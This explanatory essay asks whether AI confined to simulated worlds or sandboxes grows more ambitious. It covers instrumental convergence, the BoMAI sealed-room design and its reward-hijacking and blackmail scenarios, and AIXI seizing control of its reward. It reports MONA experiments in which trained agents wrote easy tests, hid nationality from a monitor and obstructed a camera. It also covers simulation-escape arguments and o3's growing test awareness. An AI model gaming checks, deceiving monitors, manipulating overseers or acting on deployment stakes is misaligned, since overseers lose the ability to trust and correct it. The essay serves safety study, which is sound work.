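# Would an AI Confined to a Simulated World Become More Ambitious as Its Abilities Grow?

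## What it would mean for a confined AI to grow more ambitious

A confined AI is one whose actions are meant to take effect only inside a bounded environment. Developers confine AI systems to train them where mistakes do little harm, and to test them before they can do damage elsewhere. Since at least 2008, researchers have worried that a system with a small, seemingly harmless goal might seek much more as its abilities grow. It is hard to say whether that worry applies to a system that has only ever acted in a small artificial world, partly because "more ambitious" can mean several different things.

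In a simple example, a developer builds a simulated world, an artificial environment with its own objects and rules. It has a few rooms, some locked doors, and gold coins on the floor. An agent (a program that selects actions) moves through the rooms, and a training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour brings in coins. The basic idea comes from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), an analysis of whether AIs might perform well in training only in order to gain power later. The rooms and doors are added here to make it easier to picture.

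The simulated world runs on a computer, and the developer may put that computer in a sandbox, a computing environment wholly or partly cut off from outside systems. People often confuse the simulated world with the sandbox. In the simulated world, the collector can normally act only on coins, doors and walls. The sandbox determines what its program could reach if it acted on something else, such as a file or a network connection. An AI that writes software in a sandbox may have no simulated world at all, only a machine with few or no connections.

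Training proceeds in episodes, which are the stretches of activity whose consequences it rewards or penalises. For the collector, an episode might be one run through the rooms, after which the coins go back to their places. Carlsmith warns that what a developer calls an episode may not match the stretch that training responds to. If leaving a door open on one run lets the collector gather more coins on the next, and training rewards that, then the episode covers both runs, even if the developer counts them as two episodes.

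Saying that an AI has goals need not imply that it has feelings or wishes. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) treat a system as planning towards goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An AI pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. If the collector's final goal is coins, getting a key is an instrumental goal only while some locked room still has coins in it.

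### Where the worry comes from

The modern argument that an AI whose goal is to collect coins would go after more than coins goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. The paper predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro used the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so letting anyone switch it off is a very bad move by the standard of its own goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the example to resources. The robot would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. It could get them by breaking into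 computers and robbing banks.

Money and survival aren't part of the robot's goal and matter only because they help with chess. Omohundro made this plainer on his website, Self-Aware Systems, where he stated each drive as a conditional. If the goal is good chess, and more resources help with good chess, then the system should try to get more resources. The conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, that more resources help.

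The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in its general form and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different circumstances. He infers that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* keeps the thesis almost word for word, though according to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, it ends with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The convergent values Bostrom proposes are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

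The thesis concerns what would be useful to an agent. It does not imply that a clever enough system would come to value power for its own sake, and Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for roughly this reason. He points out that filing a tax return helps with most of the things people want, yet nobody has a drive to do it. It is a further claim that agents are likely to pursue what is useful to them. Gallow rejects that inference, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that the version about power contains some truth but may be of little use in predicting behaviour.

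Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. If the coin collector's goal is only to collect coins in the current episode, surviving past the end of the episode does not help it achieve that goal.

### Four dimensions of ambition

Ambition here means how much better an AI could achieve its goals if it had more time, resources, reach or power. Carlsmith uses the word similarly, though he concedes that what it amounts to "isn't clear". He contrasts an AI that has to maximise the number of paperclips across all of time and space with one that has to make between three and five paperclips before five o'clock today. The second can get more than 99% of the value available under its goal without doing anything drastic. Ngo and colleagues call goals "broadly-scoped" if they apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks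 or unprecedented situations.

Ambition has four dimensions that matter for a confined AI, and a goal can be large in one and small in another.

- **Time.** The collector's goal might cover coins in this episode only, or coins at any time. A goal that gives weight to consequences after the episode has ended is a beyond-episode goal.
- **Extent.** The goal might concern the coins in one room, or every coin in the simulated world, or conceivably anything outside that world that counts as a coin.
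- **Resources.** "Every coin in this room" runs out of uses for extra help once the room is empty. "As many coins as possible" may never do so.
- **Cost.** The collector may or may not give up coins in hand, break down walls, or risk a shutdown for the sake of more. Omohundro's chess robot turns dangerous at exactly this point, since nothing in its goal counts against harming people.

Two of Bostrom's examples show how an AI with a modest goal could still have reason to seek far more resources than the goal seems to require. In the first, a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) cares only about what happens in one small volume of space. With advanced enough technology, it would have reason to harvest resources from far beyond that volume, to defend it and to compute better ways of using it. In the second, an agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep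 acquiring resources to check again that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before but still worth something, so the agent has no reason to stop, provided the extra effort has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected value.

That proviso matters a lot, because a collector that loses even a little value with each extra move will stop counting its coins fairly soon. A limited target is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears when extra moves lose no value, and a better one when they do. Anyone judging a confined AI should probably ask whether extra moves lose value as early as they ask what its goal is.

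### How far it cares and how far it can plan

The time dimension also requires distinguishing an AI's goal horizon from its planning horizon. The goal horizon is how far into the future outcomes still matter to the AI. The planning horizon is how far ahead it can plan and still carry the plan out. Either horizon can be long while the other is short.

Suppose an AI's goal is to collect coins over all time, but it can plan only a few moves ahead. It would pick up the nearest coin, then the next nearest, and look modest to an observer. If its planning improved while its goal stayed the same, it might start to forgo coins now to get coins much later. Another AI might plan very well over months but give no weight to anything after the current episode. Better planning would help it collect more coins in that episode but give it no reason to prepare for the next one.

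Carlsmith uses a larger case to show why this matters in practice. Suppose that no AI could seize control of its own reward process for at least six months. An AI that cares only about reward within a shorter episode then has no incentive to work towards seizing control, however well it plans. He adds that this is less reassuring as episodes get longer, and that it can fail in odd ways. For example, an AI that wants nobody ever to edit the record of its reward has a reason to hold on to power indefinitely, even if the episode is short.

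Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives general support for separating the planning horizon from the goal horizon. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the planning horizon is part of an AI's intelligence and the goal horizon is part of its final goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man might plan superbly and would still accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday.

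The thesis is about which combinations are possible, but training may favour some of them. Ngo and colleagues think broadly-scoped goals could appear if developers train systems directly on long-horizon tasks. The same training would presumably improve long-range planning, so the horizons of a system's goals and its planning could grow together even if neither requires the other.

### Five explanations for the same conduct

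Suppose the collector, after long training, starts leaving coins on the floor and spending its time on a locked door at the edge of the map. At least five different things could explain this apparent increase in ambition.

The most mundane possibility is that the AI's goal is the same but its options are better. The collector still pursues coins in the current episode, but it can now open the door in time to reach a room with more coins than the floor has. Bostrom expects something like this from any growth in intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it achieve its goals. A collector of this sort would go back to the coins on the floor near the end of an episode, when too little time remained to open the door and gather the coins behind it.

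The AI's goal may also have been broader all along. Carlsmith notes that "get gold coins on the episode" and "get gold coins over all time" may do equally well in training if the agent has no information that other episodes exist, or has few chances to trade coins now for coins later. Training then favors neither goal. A collector with the broader goal would act differently only once it learned that opening the door would bring more coins in later episodes. It would then work on the door even in the last moments of an episode, when doing so meant collecting fewer coins in that episode. Ngo and colleagues describe a small experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a similar structure. Agents were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key, and boxes outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents gathered far more keys than they could use.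 This could look like new ambition, but the agents had probably learned to pursue keys during training. The experiment supports the idea that training can leave a goal undetermined without anyone noticing, though it doesn't show that the hidden goal will be an ambitious one.

A third possibility is that the goal really has changed, which further training might cause. Carlsmith imagines a scientist AI whose goals keep shifting during training until it aims to understand as much about the universe as it can. In the coin collector, the sign of such a change would be that an earlier saved copy, with the same skills and the same information about the door, would have left the door alone.

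Reflection might also lead the AI to change its goal, but on the classic accounts it should seldom enlarge a final goal. Omohundro expects his chess robot to resist anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom likewise counts keeping one's final goals among the convergent values, though he allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal so that others will trust it in a deal. These accounts assume an agent that already has precise goals, which trained systems may not have. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know precisely what those values are. Ngo and colleagues observe that people who grow up seeking the approval of their neighbours often end up seeking it from strangers across the world. A collector that came to treat coins as one case of wealth in general would have broadened its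 goal in a similar way.

The collector may also have lost track of its task. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective during a run, and plain error can look much the same. After many steps spent on doors, the collector keeps working on doors. It may cover more ground than ever, yet open the last door and walk away from the coins behind it. Its activity has spread, but this serves none of its goals, so its ambition in the sense above has not grown.

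Finally, people may have given it a larger task. For example, someone might tell the collector to spend many runs filling a vault behind the door. This requires an agent that takes instructions, as many current systems do. Tarsney describes "language agents" that receive an objective in ordinary words, form a plan and carry it out. Ngo and colleagues mention that OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it then followed them in French too. They suggest that more advanced systems might extend instruction-following to longer and more ambitious tasks than any in their training. The agent's final goal would still be to do as instructed, but achieving it would take more work. If the agent loses interest in the door once the instruction is withdrawn, the ambition came from the people who gave the instruction.

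Several of these can be true at once. A bigger assignment might give the collector enough time and tools for a goal that was always broad to make a visible difference for the first time. Ngo and colleagues point out that an agent with a better model of its world will probably blunder less in unfamiliar situations, but will also pursue a wrong goal more competently.

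## Checking whether anything outside the confinement would help the AI

Whether a confined AI has a reason to act on the outside world depends on its set-up as well as its goal. Suppose an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward. If we know which rewards it is trying to increase, we can trace how its actions might change them. If any of those effects would pass through the outside world, the agent may have something to gain there, and a more capable agent is more likely to discover it. Otherwise, greater ability gives the agent no reason to look outside.

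In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, there is usually a way to get more reward through the outside world. An agent that could overpower people could score well without doing the task its designer intended, by seizing whatever delivers the reward, setting it to the maximum and removing anyone who might interfere. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call this reward hijacking. They regard it as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, and they designed an agent that would gain nothing from it.

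### A sealed room and a short episode

The agent is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is myopic in that it gives no weight to anything after its current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. At each step, BoMAI prints text, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer first completes the episode by giving BoMAI a reward of 0 and a blank observation for every remaining step, and then the door opens. There is also a time limit, so the episode ends even if the operator never presses the button. When an operator returns and starts the next episode, the door locks again.

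If an episode has ten steps, worth up to one point each, and the operator opens the door with four steps left, BoMAI loses up to four points. The operator might then do whatever BoMAI has talked him into, such as building it a bigger computer or putting it in charge of a bank. None of this can restore the four points or add to those from the first six steps, because the episode ends before he leaves the room. Points from later episodes don't count toward this one. BoMAI therefore does best by keeping the operator in the room and getting him to enter high scores.

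"Unambitious" therefore has a narrow meaning here. BoMAI may still seek any power available inside the room, and it has an incentive to flatter or mislead the operator if that raises its score. The operator is there because some tasks, like judging a research proposal, need a person to do the scoring. Cohen and colleagues don't count him as a safety measure.

The argument needs both a sealed room and a short episode. If the room weren't sealed, an agent that cared only about the current episode could still act on the outside world and benefit before the episode ended, if it was quick enough. If the room were sealed but the agent's horizon had no limit, it could persuade the operator to do things outside that would benefit it in a later year. The coin collector can gain from the file that records its coins if it can reach the machine holding that file during a run, however little it cares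 about the next run. So the check has to cover everything the agent can affect before its last reward arrives, which may be a great deal in a sandbox with a network connection.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a building for sealing off the AI. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a cage around it that blocks radio waves. He types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and the structure blows up with him inside. They consider the risk to him much lower than a coal miner's. They think a nation or a large company could afford the building.

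### What BoMAI has to believe about its reward

BoMAI acts on what it believes would help it, which may differ from what actually would, because it begins without knowing how the room works. Its beliefs are world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward from the history so far and the next action. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model it considers most probable and uses it to plan the whole episode.

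To help BoMAI learn, a human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes. BoMAI calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way. Cohen and colleagues prove that these calls become rare, that BoMAI's predictions about the results of its own course of action converge on the truth, and that in the long run it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. These results require the models BoMAI considers to include a true model of the world.

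Even a world-model that predicts accurately could give BoMAI a reason to influence events outside the room. When the operator types a reward, the computer stores the number in its memory. One world-model might treat the reward as the number he typed, while another might treat it as whatever a certain memory cell holds. As long as nobody has tampered with the cell, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of ordinary experience can show which is right. But if the reward is whatever the cell holds, BoMAI might benefit from tricking the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that ends with the cell being overwritten.

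Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can behave badly even in a situation where a diagram of causes and effects looks reassuring. They expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists, so they don't rely on keeping BoMAI ignorant of it. They want BoMAI to know about that world and to believe, correctly, that nothing there can change its score.

### Penalising models that track the outside world

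Since experience can't rule out the memory-cell model, the prior has to make it unlikely. The prior is the weight BoMAI gives each world-model before seeing any evidence. Cohen and colleagues define every world-model as a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes) with two working memories. One has only l cells, and the other is unlimited, but the machine can't use the unlimited one during an episode.

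The machine must produce each episode's rewards during that episode. If the rewards depend on what the operator later does in the corridor, the machine has to compute what happens there with the small memory it has during the episode. A machine whose rewards depend only on what happens in the room can leave everything else until the episode is over, when its memory is unlimited. In effect, it treats the outside world as frozen during the episode.

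The prior weight of a world-model is proportional to β^l, where l is the number of cells the model uses and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Ten extra cells cut a model's weight by a factor of about a thousand if β is one half, and by a factor of ten billion if β is one tenth. A small enough β should make BoMAI drop the memory-cell model, provided that model needs more cells.

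Cohen and colleagues have to assume that any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign uses more memory within an episode than the true one. They call this the Space Requirements Assumption. A world-model is benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. For example, a model that predicts the number the operator types is benign, but one that predicts the later contents of the memory cell isn't.

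Under this assumption, "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves the Eventual Benignity theorem. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign world-models after some episode approaches 1.

The proof uses an earlier result of Hutter's about prediction, which implies that from some episode onwards BoMAI's most probable model is always very accurate. If β is small enough, it is also very likely that from some episode onwards this model uses no more memory than the true one, because the penalty outweighs any lucky run of predictions a larger model might have had. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, so once both conditions hold, BoMAI picks only benign models.

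### How much the theorem settles

Nobody can build BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. They compare BoMAI to minimax, an idealised method of searching a game that was devised long before practical programs such as AlphaZero, and hope that BoMAI's safety features will carry over to a system that can be built.

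The guarantee also doesn't specify how many episodes it takes for BoMAI to become safe, so there could first be a dangerous period in which BoMAI is capable but still wrong about its reward. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" answers this concern only informally, with what it calls "hand-waving". Its argument is that BoMAI would probably learn quickly, perhaps from the mentor's episodes, that opening the door ends the rewards. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it would learn this well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before it is confined.

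A smaller β also has a drawback, which Cohen and colleagues don't discuss at length. The true world-model needs a fair amount of memory just to represent the room and the person in it. A smaller β penalizes memory more heavily, so it lowers that model's prior weight, which loosens their limit on how often BoMAI needs the mentor. Making the safety result more certain therefore seems to weaken the guarantee about how fast BoMAI learns.

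Most of the doubt is about the Space Requirements Assumption, which remains unproved. Cohen and colleagues ran a small test of a looser version, that a larger environment takes more memory to model. They used ten simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments with a leaderboard. For each task, they looked at the neural-network agents that scored above the median and selected the one whose widest layer was narrowest. They used that width as a proxy for memory and the number of variables describing the task's state as a proxy for the environment's size. The widths were 8 to 24 for tasks with 2 to 4 variables, 64 to 128 for those with 6 to 11, and 400 and 1,600 for the two with 24.

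The trend fits the assumption but is weak evidence for it. People often choose layer widths out of habit, and a network can pick good actions without containing a model of its world. Testing the assumption requires comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, and Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on that. They claim only to have shown that the assumption is testable.

The objection they worry about most is blackmail. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high reward. BoMAI doesn't care about the outside world, but the operator does, so his expectations about outside events could affect the reward even if the events themselves can't. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, whether he knows it or not. Once threatened, he can avoid the damage by doing nothing outside that BoMAI's words might have prompted,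 so the threat isn't credible. They add that worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most believable threat BoMAI could make.

This reply is fairly convincing for open threats. BoMAI's short horizon also helps, since it would have had no reason to prepare a trap in an earlier episode for this one. The reply doesn't cover an operator who leaves the room with a faulty plan that he believes in. Cohen and colleagues concede that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing and is correct only so far as the operator can tell the difference. They don't class this as a dangerous failure, because people can find the mistake and try again. Whether it is dangerous depends on what people did with the answer in the meantime, though BoMAI would gain nothing from the damage.

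### A reward maximiser with a long life

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described in 2005, has no episode limit of this kind. It considers every computable hypothesis about its world, updates on the evidence, and chooses actions for the reward they will bring over its future. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a follow-up to the BoMAI paper, points out that one of these hypotheses is that AIXI's reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. The hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably come to accept it. The paper concludes that if any plan would let AIXI take over the world and control that key from then on, AIXI would find the plan and carry it out.

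AIXI causes harm here because its belief about its reward is correct. BoMAI could hold much the same belief and do no harm, since no key that anyone presses after the door opens can affect the episode whose reward it maximizes. Moving AIXI into BoMAI's room would probably not help for long, because AIXI would still value rewards that come after the door opens, and it could influence the outside world through the operator who leaves.

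The follow-up also completes the prior. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues penalised only the l cells of memory and left open how the prior should treat a Turing machine's internal states, which can also store information. The 2021 version adds log₂ S to the memory count of a machine with S internal states, because doubling the number of states is worth one extra cell. They prove that the completed prior has finite entropy, meaning that BoMAI starts with only a finite amount of uncertainty to remove. Their results about learning depend on this.

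One clarification in the follow-up makes the Space Requirements Assumption look more demanding. Cohen and colleagues note that a world-model can fail to be benign either because its rewards depend on the outside world or because they correspond to nothing recognisable. The assumption has to cover both kinds of model, but the intuition behind it is that tracking the outside world takes extra memory, which gives no obvious reason to expect the second kind to need more. The follow-up still does not prove the assumption, and the evidence for it is the same ten control tasks.

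Two new variants of BoMAI are designed to give answers that are correct as well as convincing. In one, two agents in the same sealed room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question before a human judge, and both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. The other has no reward. It writes a text for the operator, who then estimates how likely some event is, and it tries to make his estimates accurate. Although that goal sounds helpful, Cohen and colleagues say that without the box this agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with someone better at forecasting.

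### A short horizon in practice

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a practical method related to BoMAI that shortens the horizon much further, to a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind as a way to train existing models. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task), in which an early action sets up the exploit and a later one collects the reward, as in BoMAI's imagined scheme with the memory cell.

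Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent so that its action at step i maximises the sum of all the rewards still to come:

r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

Here T is the last step, and later rewards may count for somewhat less. MONA keeps only the reward for the current step and adds an approval score:

r(i) + approval(i)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. An agent can still learn to lay foundations, because the overseer recognises good ones and scores them well. But it gets nothing extra if an action later helps in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

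Farquhar and colleagues prove this consequence using the tracing described above. An agent has a control incentive over something if the agent's action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward the agent is trying to increase. Under ordinary training, the agent has control incentives over every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has them only over the state its action immediately affects and the reward and approval for that step, so it still has a reason to impress the overseer.

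Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments designed to encourage cheating. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model wrote correct tests that were too easy and then poor code that passed them, so it scored high during training but low on separate, better tests. With the same feedback, MONA led to a lower training score but better code. The pattern held over ten runs of each method. The starting point was rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

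In the second environment, the same language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The environment was designed so that the right answer was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the rewritten text.

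Both methods kept the monitor's average penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, while the ordinarily trained agent scored higher. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which was more doubtful about an English applicant than about a Welsh one with identical finances. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationalities and nothing else, this agent's score fell sharply and MONA's didn't change. They ran five repetitions.

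In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent hid the information anyway. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. This weakens the evidence that the agent learned to hide information because it was monitored. The experiment is better evidence that an agent trained with a longer horizon learns to coordinate its steps.

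The third environment bears most directly on ambition because its horizon could be varied. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. There are two blocks, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can push both into the hole and score twice. This increases its total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

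With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single block as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to obstruct the camera. The task, grid and reward were the same, so the longer horizon caused the tampering. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it performed well without tampering. This is a toy environment in which a simple procedure calculated the agent's behaviour, so the horizons that worked here can't be carried over to a large model.

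MONA fails if the approval depends on what really happens. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether that decision was right. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries again. It still wasn't rewarded for its own later decision, but the approval of each summary now depended on the copy's decision. Training a confined AI in short steps therefore does little good if each step's score depends on later outcomes.

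### What a short horizon costs

Almost by definition, MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training, which optimises that reward directly. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so MONA would be unlikely to find anything like it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses nothing if approval is perfect, but perfect approval would require someone who already knew how good each move was. They also prove that if approval is based on how well an expert could expect to do after each move, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

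They don't recommend MONA for current models, both because of this drawback and because those models can do only limited harm. They would first try better monitoring, and save MONA for when the stakes are so high that nobody trusts the monitors to catch everything. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to lengthen the horizon and, for now, little safety reason to shorten it. It would be unwise to assume that a capable agent was trained with MONA unless its developer says so.

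The evidence from a fourth environment, a series of auctions, is weaker. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various signals but never settled on a scheme, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up. They published their code for the grid, so others can rerun that part, but they kept some details of the language-model training private, which makes the coding and loan results harder to reproduce.

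They also show that a short horizon doesn't strictly rule out a long-term scheme. An agent may take the first step of one because that step happens to earn a high reward at the time, and then be in a position to exploit it. They think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for such schemes, and unlikely in the real world.

MONA removes the incentive that training creates, but that doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave. Farquhar and colleagues accept that if developers instil a stable character in a model, it might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. BoMAI avoids this problem by definition, since its algorithm maximises only the current episode's reward. No line of code fixes a trained network's goal in this way, so a short horizon in training doesn't by itself show that the model's own goals are short-term.

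## Finding out what the AI takes its world to be

An AI can aim only at things it represents in some way. If the coin collector has no notion of anything beyond its rooms, "as many coins as possible" means as many as the rooms hold. But if it learns that its world runs on a computer, that people own the computer, and that there are many other computers, the same goal could give it much more to do. Anyone judging whether a confined AI will become more ambitious therefore needs to know what it believes exists, and whether it will find out more as it becomes more capable.

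BoMAI's designers expected a capable agent to work out that there is an outside world. Other researchers have hoped to keep the agent ignorant of it.

### Raising an AI in a world of its own

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that people should first build AIs of human level and above in virtual worlds. An AI with a body in our world could compete with us for space and energy, and physically hurt us. In a virtual world, it can do as it likes while its makers watch it before deciding whether to give it access to ours.

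Chalmers concluded that preventing all leaks from such a world, though ideal, is impossible or at least pointless, because an AI that affects no one is useless. Even watching the AI lets some information out, and the people watching can release it. An AI that knew about them could promise to cure diseases if they gave it access to the outside world. If it had read enough human writing to understand their psychology, it might get them to release it through its behavior alone, without talking to them.

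Chalmers therefore wanted to keep information from leaking in. The makers shouldn't communicate with the AI or tell it about themselves, and they should build its world with as few quirks as possible, since quirks hint at a designer. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators, Chalmers repeated that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes.

One variant Chalmers discussed would limit the AI's ambition quite directly. The makers could run the AI's mind separately from the physics of its world, as many virtual worlds already do. The AI could study its body and surroundings as closely as it liked and never find its own brain. It would probably conclude that minds aren't physical, and it would struggle to improve itself because the machinery it runs on is outside its world. Chalmers didn't expect any virtual world to hold a superintelligence that wanted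 to leave. He recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the AIs are weaker.

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) uses a similar idea in a plan for testing values. Its "simboxes" are simulated worlds, usually low-tech fantasy settings with magic in place of technology, where agents grow up, compete and die without learning that anyone is watching. Human judges observe them and score how altruistic each agent design turns out to be, while almost no information from outside enters the simulation.

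The last test measures ambition. The agent that wins its world can either die to bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or leave them dead and keep permanent power over the world.

The test works only if the agents don't know about it. Cannell points out that an agent which believes its life is a trial, with a reward afterwards, has an instrumental reason to behave well whatever it values. Human societies have repeatedly come to believe something like this. He therefore thinks it will be harder to design worlds without such religions than to stop agents from breaking out. He argues for simboxes but reports no experiments.

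### Whether a capable AI would see through it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are sceptical of a related plan they have heard from people at AI companies. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. Even in the real world, the AI might then suspect it was still in a simulation and behave itself. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that a capable AI would know when it had reached reality.

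One reason they give is that reality is big enough to explain where the AI came from, since it includes primates who could have built it. It also holds far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its laws are simple and make it look like a complete world, whereas an AI in Minecraft looks like something added to a video game. Reality also responds in ways that are very hard to fake. If a superintelligence made a trade on the stock market, a billion trades by minds of human intelligence might follow within a day. The operators of a simulation could easily produce a billion stupid trades, but they would struggle to make them intelligent.

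This is a good argument that an AI could recognise reality on arrival. It is less clear that an AI could recognise a simulation from inside, with nothing to compare it to. The first reason still applies here to some extent, because an AI that reasons carefully should become suspicious if nothing in its world could have produced it.

The strongest reason to think the AI wouldn't suspect it is in a simulation is that it might lack the concepts to do so. Cannell wants agents that have no words for computation or simulation and have only ever sensed the physics of their own world. He says an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our reality than we have to accept a world with four spatial dimensions. He doesn't think intelligence alone would help much, because what a mind can work out depends on what its civilisation already knows. Einstein, raised in a village around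 400 BCE, might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and would more likely have been a farmer.

Plato had never seen a computer, yet he imagined prisoners who take shadows on a wall for the whole of reality. Cannell's own survey of religions also suggests that people without modern technology readily believe in a world beyond this one. But they have no idea how to act on that world. The same ignorance may be enough to keep an agent's plans inside its own world, although it wouldn't stop the agent from behaving well in case it is being judged.

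The bigger limitation is that the answer covers only agents who have learned nothing about us. Cannell accepts that a moderately superhuman AI that had read much of the internet could be hard to contain and would spoil the test, and he advises against trying. Language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so his argument doesn't apply to them. An agent that knows only a fantasy world would also be of little use outside it. Cannell mainly plans to test designs, and developers would then train a successful design on human knowledge. The trained agent would know of far more things it could want than the agent that passed the test, and it might choose differently.

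### How often models recognise a test

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that today's AIs can often tell when someone is testing them. A model that recognizes it is probably being tested has evaluation awareness, so its picture of its world includes somebody who set the task and will look at the result.

Training can enlarge this picture without anyone intending it. The clearest example is o3, a reasoning model made by OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only at capabilities. They tested versions of the model from different points in that stretch on alignment evaluations, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. The evaluations came from work with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for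 deceptive behaviour.

The model's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 2% of cases at the start of training and 20.6% by the end, although the training had included no alignment scenarios. The figure stayed at zero on tests of hard engineering tasks, so the model hadn't begun to suspect alignment tests everywhere.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, even in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often merely because it was writing more.

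In another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned more about the evaluation as training went on. This increase did not occur in a second version, where a score below the threshold would block deployment. The model apparently thought more about the world outside the task when a high score could have bad consequences for it there.

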